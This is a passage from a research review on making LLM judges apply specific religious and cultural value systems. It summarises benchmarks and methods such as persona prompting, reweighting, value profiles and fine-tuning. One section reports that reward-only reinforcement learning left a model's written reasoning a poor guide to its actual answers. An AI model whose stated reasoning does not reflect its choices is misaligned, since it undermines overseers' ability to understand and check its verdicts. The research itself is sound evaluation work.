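| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Secular philosophy | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

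Adding one line about the user's faith raised the Sunni score by half a point, and then adding the full guide raised it by less. Models therefore know more about these traditions than their default advice suggests. Naming the faith did less to keep models from changing their advice. Under pressure, they partly abandoned about one in six answers that were correct at first. With the full guide, three of the five models lost almost nothing. Sunni Islam and Catholicism still had the lowest scores, perhaps because models are reluctant to state binding rules or because the scoring instructions for those traditions are stricter.

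These results depend on the judges being right. The two judges gave identical scores in 75.4% of cases, and their scores correlated at 0.83. But both used the same instructions, so any mistakes in those instructions would affect both. The instructions also specified much of the scoring. In the assisted-death case, endorsing the death scored −1, and a bare refusal with no mention of palliative care scored at most 0. Such detailed instructions are sensible for a benchmark, but the results can't show how a judge would do if the prompt said only "Judge as a Catholic would."

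Human checks of the judges were limited. Three co-authors each reviewed ten scenarios from one tradition (Sunni, Jewish or Catholic), including some of the judges' verdicts, but the paper doesn't say how often they agreed with those verdicts. The review of the Jewish scenarios led to corrections in the guide and in the instructions for four scenarios. Judging the advice again after these corrections barely changed the average, though corrections to 4 of 48 scenarios couldn't have moved it far. No human raters scored the full set of conversations.

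### A Christian judge with no Christian pool

The closest published case to a judge asked to apply religious values is *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026). Its judges scored 20 models' answers to questions about seven areas of life, such as health, money and faith. In one version, the judges used general criteria drawn from many worldviews, and in the other, each judge took the role of a Christian expert and used Christian criteria.

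The average score fell from 78 out of 100 under the general criteria to 61 under the Christian ones. It fell by 31 points on questions of faith but by only 5 on health. The order of the models also changed. Grok 4 tied for first under the general criteria, with 85, but scored 63 under the Christian ones, behind Qwen3-235B with 70.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to a secular outlook. However, they have only the judge's scores with and without the standpoint, and the shift ratio also requires the pool's score. If Christians would have given these answers 70 on average, the judges lowered their scores too much, and if they would have given 50, the judges didn't lower them enough. The researchers plan to involve theologians, pastors and lay people in later work.

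One of their examples hints that the judge applied a caricature of the tradition. An answer about forgiving a friend lost marks partly because it didn't refer to Scripture, although an answer can score highly under the benchmark's rules without citing the Bible. The evaluation also contains the false claim that the answer never mentions reconciliation.

Different Christian judges may also reach different results. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had the highest Christian score of the 20 models. In *FaithfulBench*, the ordinary version came last of five in all three Christian traditions when the user's faith was unstated. The versions and questions differed, and only *FaithfulBench* had users push back, so both results could be correct. Ratings from Christians would help show which judge is closer to their views.

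### Why agreement with other models isn't enough

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat all religious conversions alike. Each of 20 models was told that the user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and was asked for its thoughts. The 14 options, which included atheism and agnosticism, made 182 ordered pairings. GPT 5.4, acting as the judge, rated each response from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it).

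The models tended to support people joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths more than people leaving them, and to do the reverse for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven. The researchers don't call this bias, because religions differ in how they receive converts and in what membership demands.

GPT 5.4 was chosen from six candidate judges because its ratings were closest to the consensus of the others. This method can't identify a judge that is faithful to a religion. Suppose five candidates choose the default answer on all 50 conflict pairs in a Sunni test, and the sixth sides with the Sunni pool every time. The sixth is the only faithful judge, but the method would reject it first because it never agrees with the others. Models that share training data and default values can easily make the same mistake.

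The method is less of a problem in this study because the judge only rated how encouraging a response was. Six people from the research group rated 28 responses, and 88% of GPT 5.4's ratings were within a point of their consensus. This agreement supports the ratings of encouragement, but it doesn't show whether a Catholic would consider the advice faithful.

A judge told to apply a particular value system shouldn't aim for symmetry. From a Catholic standpoint, good advice would usually help a doubting Catholic remain in the Church, and would welcome someone drawn to Catholicism. A judge that applied Catholic values faithfully would therefore be uneven in the same way as some of these models. This unevenness is a concern when nobody has assigned the judge a standpoint.

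### What silence about religion suggests

Models rarely mention religion when giving everyday moral advice. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions, such as how to practise forgiveness or save a marriage after infidelity. A judge gave full credit for any reference to a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation. Only about 8% of answers received full credit.

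Wingate and colleagues also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect a religious reference in answers to a larger set of 343 questions. The typical rating was about 3 out of 5, meaning "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions where people's expectations and models' answers differed most, so the 8% probably understates how often models mention religion on such questions.

A default judge might therefore give no credit for religious advice, or even treat it as a flaw. But this is weak evidence, because a judge doesn't have to come up with prayer itself when the answer it is judging already suggests it. Kadous and Olsen also found that whether models cite scripture depends heavily on context. When a scenario had no Islamic content, general-purpose models cited scripture in 0% to 4% of their first responses. Adding one line saying that the user was a practising Muslim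 raised this to between 64% and 98%.

A developer can test whether a judge applies a religious standpoint faithfully by adding one sentence to an answer, such as a suggestion to speak to an imam, and asking the judge to compare it with the original. If the judge is given no standpoint, its choice shows whether it rewards or penalises the religious reference. If it is told to judge from a Sunni standpoint, it should prefer the longer answer only where the advice helps. *JaleesBench* counts it as a fault to press verses on someone who hasn't asked for them.

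### How many direct tests exist?

A direct test would have a language-model judge rank answers from the standpoint of a religion, have followers of that religion rank the same answers, and compare the rankings. No published test of this kind appears to use answers whose ranking depends on religious values.

Several studies come close. Dong, Hu and Collier gave GPT-4 religion as the only trait and compared its verdicts with people's own choices, but they hadn't selected the answers to bring out religious differences. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* used Muslim and Catholic personas, but scored them on how accurately they identified hate speech. Skytland and colleagues had a Christian judge but no ratings from Christians. *FaithfulBench* had believers review a small sample, but didn't report their agreement with the judges.

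Kadous and Olsen have published every response in *JaleesBench* and both judges' verdicts, which could be used for a direct test. In 691 of 2,520 test conditions, one system received the highest possible score and another the lowest for the same situation. A developer could pair these answers, have Sunni scholars and lay Muslims separately choose between them, and run a judge on the same pairs with and without a Sunni standpoint. Because these pairs would be selected using language-model judges' scores, the test should also include some chosen at random, in case the judges missed differences that matter to Muslims.

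## Improving fidelity without retraining the judge

If a test with Sunni scholars or lay Confucians shows that a judge is applying its default values instead of theirs, the developer can try other fixes before retraining it. The easiest is to add the missing priority to the prompt. Confidence filtering is also easy, but it discards doubtful verdicts instead of correcting them. The table lists other methods, roughly in order of effort.

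| Method | What the developer needs | Judge calls per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with reasons | About four verdicts from each person, with explanations | One or two |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 5 to 15 choices from each person | One, after some preparation |
| Numeric value profiles | Many people's written reasons on similar questions | One per sampled profile |
| Interview-style backstories | Thousands of invented life stories | One per story, with a long prompt |
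| Separate score for each value | A few hundred answers that people have already scored | One or more per value |
| Reweighting | 128 to 256 verdicts from the pool | Two per attribute |

### Examples with reasons

A reason such as "B starts from what the children owe her" makes the rule behind a verdict clearer to the judge than the verdict alone does. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons help. Thirty-two trained annotators compared chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, then replayed their work and explained their choices aloud. The study tested four models on predicting each annotator's verdicts (A, B or neutral) on new pairs, given between one and eight of that person's earlier verdicts.

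| What the prompt included | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts and a log of clicks and viewing times | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Collecting reasons took about five times as long as collecting the logs, but the logs made predictions worse. The gains levelled off after four examples. Examples from a different person helped far less, so the models were learning something about the individual as well as the task.

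The gains are small, though. The models did no better than a rule that always gives a person's most common verdict. That rule would be of little use when the judge must choose between A and B in random order, but the comparison shows how much the models still missed. They also did worst on people who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with the group, and many people who hold a minority standpoint may fit that description.

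### Inferring a persona from past choices

A developer may have people's choices without their reasons. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, had a model work out the reasons and write a persona from them:

1. The model looks at a pair, explains which answer the person might prefer, and makes a guess. The program discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
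2. The program repeats this ten times on random subsets of the choices, and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices it has held back.
3. The model writes a persona based on those explanations.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the program searches again for the past choices that work best as examples.

The judge then receives the persona, the examples or both. Ryan and colleagues tested this on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. They kept only pairs on which five judges had often disagreed. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

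| What the prompt included | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic profile | not available | 53.9% |
| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The examples account for the whole gain. The persona was more useful to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 61.6% on Chatbot Arena with the persona and examples and 55.1% with examples alone. Llama 8B wrote its personas using instructions that the researchers had refined with the larger model. The Chatbot Arena figures have a margin of error of about 4 points.

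Stronger judges may gain less from the method. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68.1% to 66.4%, but raised its accuracy slightly on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned the model on the public Chatbot Arena data.

The personas also matched their users only loosely. PRISM users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona matched what the user wrote. Llama 70B's personas matched the right user 56.1% of the time and a random user about 46%. On Chatbot Arena, most personas described preferences about presentation. The largest cluster, with 93 personas, was about analytical depth, and only 8 personas were about social and environmental concerns.

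With a Confucian pool, the same method might learn Mrs Lin's preference for bullet points instead of Confucian values. The developer can make this less likely by using conflict pairs in which both answers have the same length, tone and layout.

### Numeric value profiles

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) built numeric profiles of moral values from the reasons people gave for their moral verdicts. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 verdicts and the reasons for them. When models judged the same dilemmas, autonomy made up 22.3% of the values they mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people. This more directly supports the suspicion that a default judge would favour answer A in the care-home pair.

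The researchers sorted the values in people's reasons into 60 types, such as loyalty, privacy and parental responsibility, and counted how often each came up for each topic. They drew random profiles that followed these frequencies, with a weight from 0 to 1 for each value. In the prompt, they gave the model a profile and told it to base its verdict entirely on that profile. The model judged each dilemma once for every human judgment of it, with a new profile each time.

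The researchers compared how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable. Without profiles, the best method was a panel of different models, whose rate differed from people's by an average of 22 percentage points. The profiles reduced this gap to 8 points overall, and from 31 to 5 on the most disputed dilemmas. Personas based on age and gender didn't help, and neither did profiles based on the six moral foundations.

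The result for disputed dilemmas is less impressive than it looks, because coin tosses would also come close to an even split. But they would be far off where people agree, so they can't explain the overall figure of 8 points. A fairer objection is that the researchers took the value frequencies from all the reasons in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas. They also didn't test profiles with random weights on the 60 values. Doing so would have shown how much of the gain comes from varying the prompt.

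A developer could use this method to address the loss of disagreement described in the part on caricature. They would ask the Confucian pool for reasons, count the values in them, and run the judge once with each of 20 sampled profiles. If 14 runs choose B, the developer records a preference of 0.7 for B instead of a single verdict. Russo and colleagues asked for verdicts on behaviour rather than on pairs of answers, so the gain may differ for a pairwise judge.

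### Interview-style backstories

The longer personas in VOIR DIRE made little difference, but they still lacked detail. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried much longer descriptions. They had base models, which have not been trained as assistants, invent people and answer open-ended interview questions about those people's lives. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or included irrelevant text such as computer code. The researchers produced about 41,000 of these life stories and chose ones that matched the demographics of real survey respondents.

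The models then answered the survey as the people in the stories. In the real survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 1.63 points in how they rated Democrats on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap was 0.05 when Mistral Small received demographics as a list of questions and answers, and 1.02 when it received the backstories.

GPT-4o came closer, with a gap of 1.26, using a different method based on expert summaries of a person's backstory. But its simulated partisans resembled each other too much, so the gap was 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 among real people.

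Backstories based on ten questions, which averaged 2,107 words, produced answers closer to people's than backstories based on one question, which averaged 598. Removing inconsistent answers reduced the distance between the simulated and real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. On some questions, however, a shorter type of backstory from earlier work did better.

This is indirect evidence about judges, and the method may be hard to use with them because it relies on base models, which may not follow instructions for judging. A model also invents the stories, so if it has a stereotyped idea of Confucian family life, a longer story can repeat the stereotype in more detail, and the consistency check won't remove it.

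### Scoring each value separately

The judge makes the final choice in all of these methods, so its defaults can still affect the result. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a formula to make that choice. The model scored both answers on one value at a time, such as loyalty, after seeing a definition of that value and five examples that people had scored. The examples were on similar subjects and covered every possible score. The formula then chose the answer whose scores were closest to a target profile.

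The researchers tested this on chatbot replies to moral questions, using the six moral foundations as values. When the prompt described the target profile, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right answer 54.8% of the time. Scoring each value separately raised this to 58.9%. For qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the same change raised accuracy from 57.2% to 68.4%. The method helped much more with judging an answer's quality than its moral content, though noisy moral labels could account for part of the difference.

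Showing smaller models five examples of correct choices, without scores, didn't reliably help. This seems to conflict with Ryan and colleagues' results, although their smallest model also gained nothing from examples alone. Example ratings worsened the lean in VOIR DIRE, where each rating applied to an image as a whole. Examples may be more useful when each score refers to one clearly defined value.

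Separate scoring also reduced the effect of the models' defaults. When the prompt described the target, the models did much worse on targets that were low on every value than on targets that were high on every value. With separate scores, they did about equally well on both.

Choosing the answer closest to the target could also prevent some caricature. Suppose the Confucian target for duty is 0.7, and the judge scores answer B at 0.7 and answer C, which tells the user to quit their job, at 1.0. The formula chooses B, whereas a rule that picks the highest duty score would choose C.

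The method is slow because each value needs its own prompt. But the developer can store the scores and reuse them for another standpoint by changing the target, without running the judge again.

### Learning the pool's priorities

To set a target profile by hand, a developer has to know how much each value matters. The developer can instead estimate this from the pool's verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides judging into perception, which is which answer the judge thinks has more of an attribute such as clarity or warmth, and prioritisation, which is how much each attribute counts towards the verdict.

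They had 21 models choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. The models also compared the answers on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For example, 8 judges preferred one answer about a home workout and 11 preferred the other. All 19 thought the second answer was more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer thought the first was more insightful. (These figures exclude two small models that strongly favoured whichever answer was labelled B.)

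The 85.9% covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons on which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order changed. On a single reading of each pair, judges agreed on attributes no more often than on winners (76.5% and 76.7%). Judges therefore perceive many clear cases the same way, but the study doesn't show that they do so in uncertain cases.

To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues used a logistic model:

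probability of choosing A = σ(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>87</sub>*d*<sub>87</sub>)

Each *d* is +1 if A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. Each *w* is an attribute's weight, and *b* allows for a general leaning towards A or B. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the total into a probability.

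The researchers first fitted the weights to each judge's own verdicts. Different halves of the data gave similar weights for the same judge, but the weights varied between judges. For instance, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness. The weights still differed when the researchers used the same attribute comparisons for every judge, which is good evidence that different priorities cause some of the disagreement.

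How a judge perceives attributes also affects its verdicts. The model predicted a judge's verdicts with 82.2% accuracy when it used that judge's own weights and attribute comparisons. Accuracy fell to 79.9% with another judge's weights and to 73.9% with another judge's attribute comparisons. The two substitutions aren't equivalent, so the drops can't show whether weights or comparisons matter more.

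### Reversing the care-home verdict

To adapt a judge, the developer fits the weights to the pool's verdicts instead of the judge's own. The language model and its attribute comparisons stay the same.

In an example with invented weights, the two attributes are duty to parents and respect for the user's choice, and *b* is 0. The judge correctly identifies that B shows more duty (−1) and A shows more respect for choice (+1).

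| Weights | Duty | Choice | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the judge's own verdicts | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0 | A, with probability 0.73 |
| Fitted to the Confucian pool's verdicts | 2.0 | 0.6 | −2.0 + 0.6 = −1.4 | B, with probability 0.80 |

The new weights reverse the verdict without changing the judge's underlying assessments. The judge's prompt also doesn't need to include the word "Confucian", so the label can't trigger a refusal or a stereotype.

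But if the judge rates professional care as the more dutiful choice, duty also favours A, and the total rises from 2.0 with the old weights to 2.6 with the new ones. Reweighting then raises the probability of A, the wrong answer, from 0.88 to 0.93.

### How well reweighting works

Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each of 17 datasets, using labels from people, other models or benchmarks. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset contributed disproportionately to this gain because differences in style nearly determine its labels. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

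They also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself, on four judges. The table gives agreement with the labels.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
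| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

The comparison used 256 labels per dataset, or 4,352 in total. With that many labels, reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all 35,156 labels. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

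In a separate test on three datasets, the gains from reweighting levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. That is a realistic number of verdicts to collect from a Confucian pool. Reweighting with only 32 labels per dataset made two of the four judges slightly worse.

Using all 87 attributes takes 174 calls per pair, but using six achieved most of the gain with 12 calls. For Qwen3.5-9B, agreement was 70.9% with six attributes and 71.6% with 87. For three of the four judges, reweighting six attributes also did better than listing the same six in the prompt as a rubric, which leaves their weights to the judge. The two methods did about equally well for the fourth.

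The method records only which answer has more of an attribute, so it can't detect when an answer has too much of it. A positive weight on duty therefore always favours C over B. The developer would need a second attribute, such as household harmony, with enough weight to count against C.

### Do judges share moral perceptions?

The case for reweighting depends on judges perceiving the answers correctly, and *JudgeProfile* hardly tests this for moral values. Its attributes mostly describe an answer's quality or style. They include harmfulness, respectfulness and a tendency to moralise, but not duty, loyalty or autonomy. Its labels also don't come from groups with different moral standpoints.

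Even among the attributes it includes, judges agree on some far more than others. When two of the 21 judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0%. If judges often disagree about which answer is correct, they may well disagree about which is more dutiful. People may disagree too, as the raters in Pan and colleagues' study did.

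Before collecting hundreds of verdicts, a developer can check whether the judge identifies duty to parents as the Confucian pool does. They show both the same 50 pairs of answers and ask which answer in each pair shows more duty to parents, without asking which is better. They then repeat the question with the judge assigned a liberal individualist standpoint. If the judge's answers match the pool's under both standpoints, it identifies duty correctly and new weights may be enough. If they don't, the developer should first give the judge examples that the pool has scored for duty, then test it again.

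## Training a judge to hold a different value system

Prompting and reweighting leave the language model unchanged. A judge with a Confucian standpoint in its prompt returns to its default values when the developer removes the standpoint. Fine-tuning on the Confucian pool's verdicts alters the model's parameters, so it can change those defaults. After enough training, the judge might choose answer B in the care-home pair even if its prompt never mentioned Confucianism.

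According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' cultural and political preferences harden during fine-tuning. If so, more fine-tuning is a natural way to change them. However, the differences between Gemma and Llama described earlier existed before any preference training.

A developer can train a judge on Confucian verdicts alone. They can also train it on the verdicts of many groups, with each group's name in the prompt, so that it gets better at following whichever standpoint it receives. Most of the research covers training on many groups. In either case, the developer should keep using the conflict pairs found with the original judge. If they identified the pairs again after training, a judge whose default had become Confucian would have almost no conflict pairs left, so its adoption rate would mean very little.

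### Rewarding correct answers

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares several ways of getting a small model to adopt a given perspective. It uses two datasets. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model reads a scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life, and says whether the value supports the act, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model predicts a demographic group's most common answer to a survey question, such as whether liberals think the government should do more for people in need.

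The simplest method had a model reason step by step without fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned models either to answer directly or to write some reasoning first. For the reasoning in the training examples, they used either Value Kaleidoscope's justifications, which they describe as human-written, or text from GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked it for a justification.

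The last method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model made 16 attempts at each training question. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Training then made the more successful attempts more likely. The table shows accuracy on scenarios and questions that were not in the training data.

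| Method | Llama 3 8B, Value Kaleidoscope | Qwen2.5 7B, Value Kaleidoscope | Llama 3 8B, OpinionQA | Qwen2.5 7B, OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no training | 62.4% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 77.1% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuned on human reasoning | 78.7% | 79.4% | not available | not available |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning | 76.9% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
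| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 81.3% | 72.3% | 70.2% |

Reinforcement learning did best throughout, but most of the improvement came from having labelled examples. For Llama on Value Kaleidoscope, training on answers alone added 14.7 points, and reinforcement learning added another 4.0. Both trained models beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model, which scored 76.5% and 66.3% on the two datasets using reasoning but without this training.

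Synthetic reasoning was worse than no reasoning. The researchers suspect its length was the problem, because this kind of fine-tuning gives every word about equal weight and the answer was only a few words at the end.

Reinforcement learning also needed less data. Llama trained this way matched the other methods with 10% to 20% of the Value Kaleidoscope training set. That is still about 17,000 to 35,000 examples, far more than a Confucian pool is likely to provide.

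Because the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the reasoning became a poor guide to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read samples of the reasoning without seeing the assigned perspective and picked the answer the reasoning seemed to support. On OpinionQA, its pick matched Llama's answer 94.6% of the time after training on synthetic reasoning but only 70.3% after reinforcement learning. The researchers read 20 of the mismatches from Value Kaleidoscope, and all 20 contained two-sided reasoning, with phrases like "on the other hand". They see this as a sign of pluralism, but it mostly hinders a developer trying to find out why a judge chose a particular answer.

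### Adding models of particular communities

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's main comparison is with *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024), which leaves the general model unchanged and trains small models to accompany it. The small models are six copies of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on news and social media from the American left, centre and right. Each copy writes a comment on the question. The general model picks the comment that best reflects the assigned value or group, then answers with that comment in its prompt.

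This raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.0% on Value Kaleidoscope and from 53.1% to 56.4% on OpinionQA. A developer can also add a model for another community without retraining the rest of the system. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian or African cultures moved the system's predictions closer to survey answers from those regions, by 5.2% and 6.7% respectively on the researchers' measure of distance.

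Later results are less favourable. With Llama 3 8B, the method scored 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope, barely more than the 62.4% the model scored by reasoning alone. *VALUEFLOW* tested the method with three newer models on OpinionQA, and it did worse than simply naming the group in the prompt. With Qwen3-32B, for example, the method scored 39.3%, while naming the group scored 56.6%. Perhaps comments from a small, older model now hold stronger models back.

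The general model also still chooses the comment and writes the answer, so its defaults can influence both steps. If none of the small models was trained on Confucian texts, the general model can only pick the least unsuitable comment. The method's main advantage is that it needs texts by a community rather than labelled verdicts, and for many traditions texts are much easier to find.

### Training on survey answers in Singapore

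Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tried ordinary fine-tuning on the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, taken singly and in pairs. For each of 214 questions, they treated the subgroup's most common answer as correct.

The researchers trained seven small open models on 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which were new combinations of the same traits. For instance, a model trained on Malays and on Muslims had to predict the answers of Malay Muslims. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4.1 without this training. The gain ranged from 2.9 points for Phi-4-mini to 36.4 for Sailor2-8B, a model built for South-East Asian languages. The table gives averages across the seven models for some of the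 unseen subgroups.

| Subgroup | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Hindu | 44.3% | 66.9% | 22.6 |
| Chinese Catholic | 46.5% | 65.7% | 19.2 |
| Malay Muslim | 44.0% | 62.5% | 18.5 |
| Chinese Buddhist | 44.4% | 62.1% | 17.7 |
| Malay, aged 55–64 | 39.7% | 55.2% | 15.5 |

These groups were new to the models, but the training set contained all 214 questions, and on 49 of them every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning what Singaporeans usually say and ignoring the persona. To show how much the trained models had learned about the subgroups, they could be compared with a rule that always gives the most common national answer.

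Tan and colleagues also warn that training widened the disparity between subgroups. It narrowed the gap in accuracy, but on a measure of how far off the predictions were, the relative gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups grew from 0.28 to about 0.34. Part of that increase arises because errors fell overall. Among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145, so the absolute gap shrank slightly but became a larger share of the remaining error. Still, older Malays started near the bottom and were among the groups that gained least, which is a fair reason for concern.

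The training carried over only weakly to written answers. The models explained their views in the role of a subgroup member, and a judge compared their answers with GPT-4.1's on how well they matched the group's values. Training raised the models' win rate by an average of 2.2 points, but several of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers checked that judge against three people who were Singaporean or had lived there for at least five years. Across 100 comparisons, the judge's agreement with them (weighted kappa) was 0.631 on which answer better matched the subgroup's values, but 0.318 on which sounded more like an authentic member of it. Matching the subgroup's values meant fitting the known survey result, so the 0.631 shows that a judge can check an answer against a stated position, but not that it could have worked out the position itself.

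Training on the most common answer can also erase disagreement within a group, even when that answer came from only 40% of its members.

### Measuring how strongly a text expresses a value

A judge must also be trained on how strongly an answer should express a value such as duty, or it may come to prefer answers that take duty too far, such as telling the user to quit their job. *VALUEFLOW* offers a way to measure this strength. It trains a small model to represent values but steers large models mainly through prompts, which makes it a useful contrast to fine-tuning.

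The small model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. In the first stage of training, it learns to place texts that express the same value close together, with narrow values grouped under broad ones. The second stage links four lists of values (the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values, the moral foundations, rights, and duties) through 274 shared reference points.

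To measure intensity, the researchers collected 10,000 texts for each value and had language models compare them, mostly two at a time, asking which supported the value more. They converted the results into scores with the Plackett–Luce model. For two texts with scores θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, it gives:

probability that text 1 ranks higher = *e*<sup>θ<sub>1</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>θ<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>θ<sub>2</sub></sup>)

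The rescaled scores run from −10 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly supportive). A judge can then score a new answer by ranking it among texts with known scores. Rankings were more consistent across models than direct ratings, with the sign of the score differing between models for 29% of texts, compared with 48% for direct ratings. Rankings also agreed with human labels more often (84.2% of pairs, compared with 77.4%).

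To test steering, the researchers told ten models to answer 500 prompts as someone who either strongly or slightly embraces or rejects a given value. Conformity hardly changed in either direction, which is discouraging for anyone building a judge with a traditional standpoint. When a prompt set five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated, and those marked for rejection mostly weakened without reversing. A judge given a Confucian prompt that puts duty far above everything else might therefore give too little weight to household harmony.

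The researchers also built numeric value profiles of 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data and put them in the prompt. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than when the prompt only named the group. Fine-tuning achieved a much larger gain on the same survey, but it was tested on different models and needed far more answers.

### Learning the wrong feature

Like examples in a prompt, the verdicts used for training can fit a superficial rule as well as the intended value. If the more dutiful answer in every training pair is also the more formal one, the judge may learn to prefer formal language instead of duty.

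In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea. They showed a model up to 40 choices by one user. The user always preferred options that paired one value with one superficial feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language, over options that paired another value with the opposite feature, such as justice with informal language. Then they swapped the features and asked the model which option the user would choose. They measured the share of cases in which the model picked the option with the user's preferred value. Guessing would score 0.5.

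The nine models followed the underlying value at an average rate of 0.30, and every one was below 0.5. GPT-4.1's rate was 0.24. Giving the models more examples made no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models kept mentioning the superficial features as they reasoned. Tradition was the value they followed most often, at 0.51.

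The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a low score isn't exactly an error. People could usually tell which option expressed which value, but the researchers had told them the values involved, so there is no human score for inferring the values from the choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier and learned from examples in the prompt, not from fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show that a fine-tuned judge would make the same mistake, but that is a reasonable inference because training rewards whatever predicts the verdicts, and tone is easier to detect than duty.

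Some direct evidence comes from reward models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Some edits changed the cultural content, while others only removed the culture's name, rephrased a sentence or switched the language. The best reward models reacted mainly to changes in content, but the weaker ones reacted more to the superficial edits.

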